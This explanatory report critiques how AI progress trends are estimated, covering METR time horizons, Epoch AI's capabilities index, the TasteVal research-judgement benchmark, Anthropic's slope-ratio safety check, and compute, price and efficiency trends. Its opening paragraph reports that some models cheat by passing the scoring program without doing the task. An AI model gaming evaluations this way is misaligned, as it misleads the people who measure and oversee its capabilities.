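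Cheating is another problem for the newest estimates. Some models find ways to pass the scoring program without doing the task, so METR has people review and re-score suspicious attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three horizons, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR's resampling cannot represent this uncertainty, because every resampled dataset uses the same scoring rule.

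METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

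*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is between those in METR's January table for series starting in 2023 and 2024.

This figure is second-hand, and it is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the tasks have changed again. The new long tasks also have estimated human times, and Barry found that such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 3 or 4.

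## Studies that report an acceleration in AI capabilities

AI progress also seems to have changed pace in series other than METR's. Epoch AI reports a speed-up in its capabilities index from April 2024, results on the TasteVal benchmark show a speed-up from December 2025, and Anthropic found that its own models moved above trend in early 2026. Estimates of the new pace range from less than twice to almost five times the earlier pace.

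### The 2024 bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between December 2021 and November 2025. It tested 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates, and chose the one with the smallest squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The fitted record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

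Six of the 17 models came out before the bend, and four of those (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5) appeared within 97 days in the winter of 2021–22. The record rose 14.6 points in those 97 days, although the interval around each of the four scores is between 18 and 33 points wide. The record rose only 8 points over the next two years, so the slope of 8.3 is an average of a steep rise and a much slower one.

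The ratio also depends heavily on where the series starts. Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023, but it relaxed that rule for this analysis and reports that its conclusions barely change when those models are excluded. The direction of the change is the same without them. But if the series starts with GPT-4 and the bend stays at the same date, the slopes calculated from the published scores are 2.7 and 16.2 points a year, a ratio of 6.

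Across all 17 models, the slope changes by 7.1 points a year, with a standard error of 2.3 and a t-value of 3.2. The significance threshold is about 3.0 for 17 independent points when the date of the bend is chosen by searching, so the bend is only just significant. An autocorrelation of just 0.05 in the residuals would bring the t-value below the threshold, and their Durbin–Watson statistic of 1.28 corresponds to an autocorrelation of about 0.36, which is probably an underestimate.

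Epoch AI compared the two models with information criteria instead of a test, and it did count the hinge date as a parameter. The AIC fell from 48.8 for one line to 43.6 for the hinge, and the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI also resampled the frontier points 2,000 times. The hinge had a lower AIC than the single line in 90% of the resamples and a lower BIC in about 80%.

Those percentages show that the bend does not depend on one or two models. But because every resample is drawn from data that already contain the bend, the percentages don't measure how often a straight trend would produce one by chance.

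Epoch AI's 90% interval for the slope ratio, 1.3 to 3.1, comes from resampling models as if they were independent. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors should be about 1.7 times as large. Widening the interval by that factor on a logarithmic scale gives 1.0 to 4.4, which just includes a ratio of 1, meaning no change in slope.

The interval for the date of the speed-up runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. It ends 24 days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, although Epoch AI says that the speed-up roughly coincides with their rise. The interval is compatible with that explanation if reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope. A hinge model is continuous, so it would fit the jump by moving the bend back to the point where the two lines cross. With the slopes above, a jump of about 3 points in September 2024 would put the crossing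 in April 2024.

In the data to December 2025, a single jump could explain all of the apparent acceleration. A model with a constant slope of 8.8 points a year and one jump of 7.1 points when the first reasoning models appeared has an AIC of 44.2 and a BIC of 46.7, nearly the same as the hinge model. This calculation favors the jump model by treating the date of the jump as fixed in advance.

Later data count against a model with only a jump. The record rose from 142.7 at the end of 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 13 points a year, which is about 50% faster than the rate in that model. The misdated Gemini 1.5 Pro score doesn't explain the bend either, because replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a record-setter raises the t-value from 3.2 to 3.4.

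Ho and colleagues had already found a bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. The two results are hardly independent, since the ECI implements Ho and colleagues' method and both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results.

### Four metrics and eight curves

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared how well different curves predict later data on four metrics. Two of them, the mathematics and WeirdML indices, are Epoch's own combinations of results on individual questions.

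| Metric | Earliest training data end | Six-month periods since then | Best curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | 4 | Separate lines |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 | Separate lines |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | 2 | One straight line |

The third column gives the calculated number of complete periods up to the report's publication. The entry "separate lines" means the curve that did best across the first three metrics taken together.

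Epoch AI prepared each metric in four ways:

- **State of the art on release** is the usual frontier series, with its winner's bias.
- **Named releases** keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. This removes much of the winner's bias, but someone has to decide which releases are the main ones.
- **Daily maximum** carries the best score forward to every day until a new model beats it, so pauses appear as flat stretches.
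- **Daily interpolation** draws a straight line between one record and the next, which evens out busy and quiet periods.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version of the data. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Five fell between these: a line with an optional bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a line with a slowly growing logarithmic term. The eighth was a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows both a jump and a change of slope.

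Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its error in predicting the later scores, then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process. Before running the comparison, it chose the error over the next six months as its main measure. This method is fairer than comparing fits to the whole series, because a flexible curve can't score better just by fitting noise.

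Two unconnected trend lines described the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index best. They show a one-time jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. All four ways of preparing the data led to the same high-level conclusions.

Even so, the evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. Successive windows mostly predict the same later models, so their errors are closely related, and only two to four six-month periods do not overlap. One surprising model affects the result in every window that predicts it.

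The best-performing curve also benefits from hindsight. The earliest ECI training set ends in June 2024, before any reasoning model existed, so a forecaster at that time could not have fitted the second line.

To see which curves were close to the best, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time or, in the daily series, a block of 10% of the days. A curve joined the leading group if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these variations. In a series of 20 models or fewer, beating the winner once is enough. Epoch AI describes the procedure as approximate and not a formal statistical test. Removing one model from a group of similar ones changes little, so the procedure probably makes the ranking look more stable than it is.

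WeirdML is a set of machine-learning coding problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on this kind of task. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which leaves little power to detect a break in the trend. Finding no break in WeirdML scores is therefore weak evidence that progress on such tasks was steady.

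All three metrics that accelerated mainly measure programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning, the training method that developers have been scaling up. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

### A sharper break in research judgement

The statistically strongest break in trend comes from TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments in AI research. On eight unpublished tasks, the model only proposes experiments and interprets results, while a second AI model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

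Their main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. A model that matches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the trend to seventeen models that were at the frontier when they were released. They tried a break at every release that left at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines before and after it, and took the largest F statistic. The largest was 26.5, for a break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand series resampled from a single straight line had a value that large. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it.

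Jaffe and Sherburn applied the same search to the performance multiplier, a second measure from the same runs that compares the model's final score with the expert's, regardless of how much computing either used. The largest F was 7.2, also in December 2025, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.12. They therefore kept a single trend, in which the multiplier doubles every 14.6 months (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8).

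The standard tabulated thresholds for a breakpoint search are around 6, but they assume a long series. A threshold simulated for 17 unevenly spaced models is higher, near 9 at the 5% level, based on interpolating between the published p-values. An F-statistic of 7.2 would therefore pass the standard threshold but not the simulated one. The main result is far above the simulated threshold, and would lose significance only if neighbouring errors had an autocorrelation of about 0.5, compared with 0.05 for the ECI bend.

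From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose more than eightfold. The gap arises partly because scores usually climb slowly late in a run. The expert may then need many hours for a small gain, so a model with a slightly better score can save a lot of computing. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs short, the doubling time after the break became longer, which fits this explanation. A flat success curve similarly shortens the doubling time of a time horizon.

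Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break date again each time, which few studies do. The break stayed at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the resamples and moved to GPT-5.4 in 20%. The resulting interval for the new doubling time is 1.7–5.0 months. Fixing the break date would have narrowed it to 2.3–4.8 months.

Like METR's bootstrap, this one uses the same models in every resample, so the interval doesn't account for chance in which models companies released. Six models cover the 30 months before the break, and the other eleven, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, cover about nine months after it. The break is still significant in 82% of resamples after dropping the two newest models, and in at least 91% under every other variation. One variation forced the two trend lines to meet, ruling out a jump, and gave a doubling time of 2.5 months.

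The choice between the two measures strongly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster compute trend into a forecasting model from the group AI Futures, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

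### A slope ratio as a safety measure

Anthropic uses a slope ratio to help judge whether its models have reached a danger threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets one such threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace Anthropic's research staff, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

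In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model in April 2026, Anthropic adapted Ho and colleagues' method. It combined results for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into its own version of the ECI. It then kept the Anthropic models that had set a new company record, fitted two joined lines and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It put the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, instead of searching for a date. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

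The highest ratio of later to earlier slope comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.6, where the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The only model after that break is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had announced it two months later, the slope after the break would have been about half as steep and the ratio would have been about 2.1. The ratio therefore depends on Anthropic's choice of release date as well as on the model.

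Anthropic acknowledges that the trend rests on few data points but argues that it has been steady enough that a real departure should be visible. It also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model initially looks like a break from the trend. This is a good control because the latest point tends to bend a trend line fitted to few points.

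The choice of benchmarks is the greatest source of uncertainty in Anthropic's estimate. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few determine its score. To get error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars reflect how much the score depends on individual benchmarks, but not the possibility that the whole collection favours skills at which the model is strong.

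Anthropic uses the ratio to rule out an AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that AI can't be causing an acceleration if overall progress has not accelerated. But a short series often fails to show a real change. If the true ratio is exactly 2, an unbiased estimate will be below 2 about half the time. AI could also speed up research while some other source of progress slows down, leaving the total pace unchanged.

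In this case the ratio did show an acceleration, and Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing it to AI:

1. **The people involved credited human work.** Anthropic interviewed the staff behind the advances it could identify, and they said that AI models had given no significant help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the details are sensitive.
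2. **The ratio looks backwards.** The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work of people and of earlier models. The new model's own effect on research will only appear in its successors.
3. **Individual productivity is not research progress.** Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimates that the overall gain is less than twofold. Doubling the pace this way would take an uplift roughly ten times as large.
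4. **Early claims shrank on inspection.** Several reports that the model had made a major research contribution by itself turned out to describe something smaller or different. Anthropic admits that it followed up only on positive claims, which introduces a selection bias.

The first and fourth reasons depend on Anthropic's own inquiries, so outsiders largely have to take them on trust. The second reason also limits the measure, because a slope ratio can show an AI-driven speed-up only after the models responsible are in use.

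The third reason depends on how strongly progress responds to productivity. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to a power of the productivity uplift. If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold uplift, the exponent is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only 30%. With an exponent of 0.5, a fourfold uplift would double the pace.

Results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, supported Anthropic's caution. In its system card, which came out shortly after Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it.

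Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio, however, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the calculation includes only record scores. The ratio can therefore stay high after the newest model has returned to the old trend.

### How far the studies support one another

| Measure | Analysis | Change of pace | New pace divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Epoch AI | April 2024 | 1.85 |
| Combined benchmark scores | Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | 1.95 |
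| METR's time horizon | Epoch AI | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| WeirdML V2 index | Epoch AI | None | – |
| TasteVal compute multiplier | Jaffe and Sherburn | December 2025 | 4.7 |
| TasteVal performance multiplier | Jaffe and Sherburn | None | – |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | Anthropic | Set at each of three earlier models | 1.86 to 4.3 |

The table describes more than one event. The ECI rose from 128 to 150 points between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the period of its reported speed-up. Over the same 15 months, TasteVal's compute multiplier doubled from 0.06 to 0.12, about the same rate as before. After December 2025, when TasteVal's pace rose almost fivefold, the ECI kept rising at about its 2025 rate. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI instead of time, the break remained (F of 14.5, p = 0.003). The change in models' research judgement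 was therefore much larger than any accompanying change in the general index.

Estimates of the speed-up vary even for the same series. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%. Ho and colleagues compared doubling times of 7 and 4 months and got 75%, while the rows for 2019 and 2024 in METR's January table imply 120%. The estimates differ because they use different periods and models.

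The studies of 2024 also share much of their evidence. Both the ECI and Epoch AI's mathematics index use FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. METR uses separate tasks but tests largely the same models. Agreement between the ECI and METR's series is good evidence that the acceleration does not come from an error specific to one set of tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the acceleration is more than a chance run of unusually good models, because such a run would raise both measures.

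A shared distortion in how the two scales work could also produce a bend in both. In Ho and colleagues' method, a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(C-D)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. With a larger α, the same gain in capability produces a larger gain in score. If newer benchmarks have a larger α than the fit allows for, steady progress will look faster once models are judged mainly on those benchmarks.

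The timing fits this explanation. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024, just as reasoning models did. The estimated α of the newer benchmarks is about 1.5 times that of older ones, or about twice as large without the penalty that pulls all the values together. If the true factor is 2 and the fit uses 1.5, the index overstates progress on the newer benchmarks by a third. That would raise the measured pace from 8.3 to 11.1 points a year, which would account for about 40% of the reported increase.

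The index also depends on how many benchmarks cover each subject. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it twice the influence on every model's score. Adding many similar new mathematics and coding benchmarks therefore shifts the index towards the skills that reasoning models are best at.

METR's suite could have the same problem, because it combines short software actions with much longer tasks. Suppose a long task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If its success rate on one step rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 36% to 54%. Steady progress on individual steps would therefore look like an acceleration when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

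The available data only partly support this account of METR's series. The short actions make up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, so the bend should appear when the best models start solving more than a quarter of it. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's older estimates, GPT-4 had an average score of 36% in March 2023, 19 months before the break in October 2024. The move from short tasks to long ones seems to have come too early to explain the break by itself.

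The speed-up also appears in the raw scores, so the conversion into minutes doesn't create it. The best average score rose by 9 percentage points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 19 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the multi-step effect also acts on raw scores and continues as tasks get longer, so the faster rise in scores doesn't rule out a distortion.

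WeirdML is consistent with both explanations. It is a single benchmark with a relatively small α, so a distortion from joining old and new benchmarks would not affect it. It is also outside the areas where developers have concentrated their training, so a real but narrow speed-up would not appear in it. An analyst could distinguish the two explanations by giving every record-setting model since 2023 the same tasks, chosen so that success rises equally steeply with capability on all of them, and checking whether the bend remains.

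## Trends in training compute, prices and efficiency

Training compute avoids one problem of benchmark scores because its unit, the arithmetic operation, doesn't change over time. But analysts have to list published models and estimate the compute for as many as they can, so the trend depends on which models they list and which of those have estimates. Price and efficiency trends start from similar lists and also need a definition of equal quality, which again depends on benchmarks.

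### From 3.4 months to about six

In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI estimated in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate, so their sample favored outliers and left out ordinary models.

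Training compute rose about 300,000-fold, or 18.2 doublings, between the image-recognition network AlexNet in autumn 2012 and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero 61 months later. Those two models alone give a doubling time of 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero was a poor end point, because GPT-3, released in May 2020, used only about twice as much compute. From AlexNet to GPT-3, the doubling time is 4.8 months.

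*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) covered 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or grown fourfold a year. Its list was longer than the earlier one, included less extreme models and ended later. All three differences move its growth estimate away from the earlier estimate, which resulted from including AlphaGo Zero.

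### Who gets into the census

In 2024, Epoch AI, which maintains the best-known list of models by training compute, estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024. It counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. In 2010 the list was so short that an ordinary model could be in the top ten, while by 2024 only the largest training runs could. The early points are therefore more typical of their time than the late ones, which accounts for part of the estimated growth.

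The wider category of "notable" models has a similar problem. As Ho and colleagues list the criteria, a model qualifies if it meets any one of them:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance
- historical significance, as judged by Epoch AI's staff.

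Citations take years to accumulate, so a recent model is more likely to qualify through its cost or its number of users. Both criteria favour models trained with a lot of compute.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on post-growth economics that refits Epoch AI's data, gives the most precise recent estimate. For 47 frontier models from September 2010 to August 2024, training compute doubled every 5.3 months (95% interval 5.1 to 5.5), or grew 4.8-fold a year (4.5 to 5.1). The interval assumes independent errors. If the errors of neighbouring models had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the doubling-time interval would widen to about 5.0 to 5.7 months, and at 0.8 to about 4.8 to 6.0. Fourteen years of data are enough to make the long-run rate fairly secure against serial correlation.

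### Missing figures for the newest models

The current rate is much less certain. O'Neill and colleagues kept only the models whose compute estimate Epoch AI labels "Confident". The last of these came out on 13 August 2024, although the METR series in the same study runs to November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models, so a census must either use rough outside estimates for the closed models of 2026 or leave them out.

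The gap has little effect on a long-run fit. Suppose growth had slowed from 4.8-fold to 2.2-fold a year after August 2024, and the census had gained seven fully documented models over the next two years, in line with its past average. The doubling time fitted to the whole series would rise only from 5.3 to 5.4 months, well inside the published interval. A long-run growth rate therefore can't show whether compute growth has slowed since 2024.

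Fitting only the recent models would address the right question, but the estimate would be too imprecise to answer it. The models' training compute typically differs from the long-run trend by a factor of about 2.2. At a true growth rate of 4.8-fold a year, seven models over two years with that much scatter would give a 95% interval of about 1.2-fold to 19-fold, even if every developer disclosed its compute.

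The missing values are also unlikely to be a random sample. Developers that release their models' weights tend to disclose more, and if they also train with less compute, the documented models will show a slowdown that the industry did not have. Including or omitting one model can matter as much as a year of growth. According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and a factor of five is roughly one year of growth. An analyst could fill the gaps by inferring compute from benchmark scores, but the compute trend would then partly reflect the trend in capability.

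In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. They estimate that their data cover 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Low coverage does not bias a growth rate if the coverage stays constant. But if coverage fell from 20% to 10% over six years and the measured total doubled every nine months, the actual total would have doubled every eight.

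The trend for leading systems depends less on overall coverage, because it is wrong only if the largest machines are missing from the data. That is possible, since companies, unlike public laboratories, have little reason to announce everything they build.

### Fifty-fold, two-hundred-fold or twofold

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model able to reach a given benchmark score. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. For data since January 2024 alone, the median was 200-fold. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were the most recent, so it was less clear they would last.

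Price declines measured over short windows can be very fast without any lasting change of pace. Suppose the price of some level of performance falls 20-fold in its first six months, as developers release small models that match the old leader, and then threefold a year. The measured rate is 400-fold a year after six months but about 10-fold a year after two years. A sample limited to recent data contains more series in that early phase.

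The definition of price matters even more. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated a price index of the kind statistical agencies use for computers. The index covers models across the whole market, whereas Epoch AI followed only the cheapest. The first two rows below are from Epoch AI and the others are from Zhu. A fall of 0.73 log points roughly halves the price, since *e*^(−0.73) ≈ 0.48.

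| What the price is for | Period | Yearly fall | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at a fixed score, median | All data | 50-fold | 3.9 |
| Cheapest model at a fixed score, median | Since January 2024 | 200-fold | 5.3 |
| The same models from month to month | January 2025 to August 2026 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| Models of equal capability | January 2025 to August 2026 | 2.1-fold | 0.73 |
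| Models of equal capability, without six suspect benchmarks | January 2025 to August 2026 | 1.3-fold | 0.24 |

The third row barely moves because developers seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at the old price, and an index that follows individual models misses that. To capture it, Zhu fitted

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

where *p* is a model's posted price, θ is its capability estimated from 64 benchmarks, and δ with subscript *t* is the general price level in month *t* at constant capability. The premium for capability, β, fell from 0.79 to 0.45 over the period, so one fit to all the data would have been wrong for most months. Zhu fitted a window of 13 months, kept the latest monthly change, moved the window forward a month and chained the changes together. Windows of 7, 13 and 25 months gave yearly falls between 0.41 and 0.77, though each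 series starts in a different month.

The price data are also incomplete. Only 6,158 of the 21,024 prices belong to models with a capability score, and the data cover only list prices, which leave out bulk discounts and private contracts.

The last row shows how much the index depends on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved differently across model generations, perhaps because some models had seen the questions in training. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998) but removed two thirds of the measured price decline. The index can change even when the ranking barely does because it also depends on how far apart the models are.

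### The price of a finished task

Reasoning models use more tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for) to do the same work, so the price of a token can fall while the price of a completed task does not. Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the tokens it used per benchmark task. Over a seven-month window, the token price fell by 0.51 log points a year and the task price rose by 0.47. Over a thirteen-month window, the task price fell faster than the token price.

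Zhu used the shorter window because a rule fixed in advance required the two series to share at least twelve monthly values. The per-task data covered only 17 months, so a thirteen-month window leaves just five monthly changes. Fixing the rule in advance prevents the analyst from choosing the more striking answer, but the answer is still just as sensitive to the window.

The interval for the change in the task price, from −0.45 to +1.39, includes zero. Zhu therefore treated only the gap between the two rates as established. Both indices use the same posted prices, so an unusual price moves both in the same direction and partly cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

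$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

The gap was 0.98 log points a year, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.95. The interval excludes zero only because the calculation accounted for dependence between the two indices, which narrowed it by a tenth. Treating them as independent gives an interval from −0.07 to 2.07. Zhu also noted that the bootstrap had discarded 2.2% of its resamples, always those with the least data, which makes the interval slightly too narrow. Because the lower limit is only 0.02, correcting this could be enough to make the interval include zero.

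The data support a falling token price, but they don't show whether finished work is getting cheaper.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of training compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the requirement falls about 6-fold a year, but the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. They model the capability *C* of a model trained with compute *F* as

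$$C = k\ln F + b$$

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The central values, Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, give a factor of 5.9.

The estimate of *k* relies on families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, which separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each. Because *k* is the divisor inside an exponential, small differences in it greatly change the estimated yearly gain. With Δ*b* held at 0.297, a *k* of 0.20 gives a 4.4-fold yearly gain and a *k* of 0.12 gives 12-fold. A lower *k* also raises Δ*b*, since compute then accounts for less of the progress.

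| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA family | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 family | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 family | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |
| All models with a compute figure, pooled | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Later models matching earlier ones with less compute | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The ranges are 95% intervals except in the last row, which gives the lowest and highest of ten estimates. The intervals from the pooled data and the regression do not overlap, so at least one of them is far too narrow. Compute and algorithms have improved together, so the models in the census contain little information about how much each contributed. As a result, the pooled estimate credits compute with some of the gains from better algorithms, which biases it downwards. Ho and colleagues consider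 the family method more reliable, but they distrust its highest estimate, from LLaMA 3.1, which they cannot explain.

Matching individual models is even more fragile. GPT-5 came out one month after Grok 4 and used a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, per year.

### Selecting trends by how well they fit

O'Neill and colleagues fitted exponential trends to 298 AI metrics, including compute, investment, patents and robot installations. They kept the 158 that met four conditions: an R-squared of at least 0.5, a positive doubling time, a confidence interval entirely above zero, and an interval narrower than twice the doubling time. They chose 12 of these for a chart comparing AI with Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Seven of the 12 have confidence intervals entirely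 below 24 months.

The second and third conditions remove every metric that is flat or falling, so the survivors could not have shown that part of AI was standing still. The effect of the fourth is less obvious. Let *q* be the slope's margin of error divided by the slope. The interval for a doubling time *T* runs from *T*/(1 + *q*) to *T*/(1 − *q*), so the condition becomes

$$\frac{2qT}{1-q^2}<2T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q<0.618$$

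The slope must be at least 1.62 times as far from zero as an ordinary 5% test requires. The R-squared condition is stricter than this only when the series has 15 or more points.

| Points in the series | Standard errors from zero, 5% test | Standard errors needed to pass the filters | R-squared this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 0.64 |
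| 15 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.50 |
| 47 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 0.50 |

Steep series pass far more often than shallow ones with the same scatter. With five yearly observations and independent errors of half a doubling, a series passes about 7% of the time if the quantity really grows by a quarter of a doubling a year, 25% at half a doubling a year, and 77% at one doubling a year. Halving the scatter raises the pass rate as much as doubling the growth rate does.

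The series that pass are also a biased sample. In the middle case, where the true doubling time is two years, they overstate the growth rate by about 20% on average. Their reported standard error is on average only half the true one, because a short series passes most easily when its points happen to lie close to a line. The published interval is therefore too narrow even if all the errors are independent. This bias is largest for the shortest series, and four of the 12 metrics on the chart have seven points or fewer.

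The 298 metrics are not independent evidence, because O'Neill and colleagues fitted Epoch AI's series twice, once over the full record and once from 2010, and fitted series with categories such as country or sector both whole and split by category. They do not report how many of the 140 rejected metrics were flat, falling or noisy. Publishing all 298 slopes would have shown how typical the fast trends are.

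A series can also look smooth because of how it is built. The tightest fit on the chart is for the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips, which doubles every 9.8 months, with an interval of 9.5 to 10.1 months and an R-squared that rounds to 1.00. Each of the series' 24 quarterly values is a running total that contains most of the previous one, so an unusually good quarter raises every later point. If the errors had an autocorrelation of 0.9, the interval would be about 8.6 to 11.3 months, more than four times as wide.

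## Trends in counts of AI incidents

People use counts of AI incidents to judge whether harm from AI is growing. An event is counted only after someone has noticed it, linked it to AI, reported it and checked that it is not already in the total. People do these things differently from year to year, so the count can change even when the amount of harm does not.

### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, relies on volunteers' submissions and human editors. An event qualifies if an AI system played an important part in a specific harm or near-harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is a source document, from an incident, which is the event it describes. Editors add a second article about the same event, or a later lawsuit over it, to the existing record. *Lessons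 for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives totals of over 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, about four reports per incident. Editors search the database for duplicates, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that suggests which existing incident a new report belongs to.

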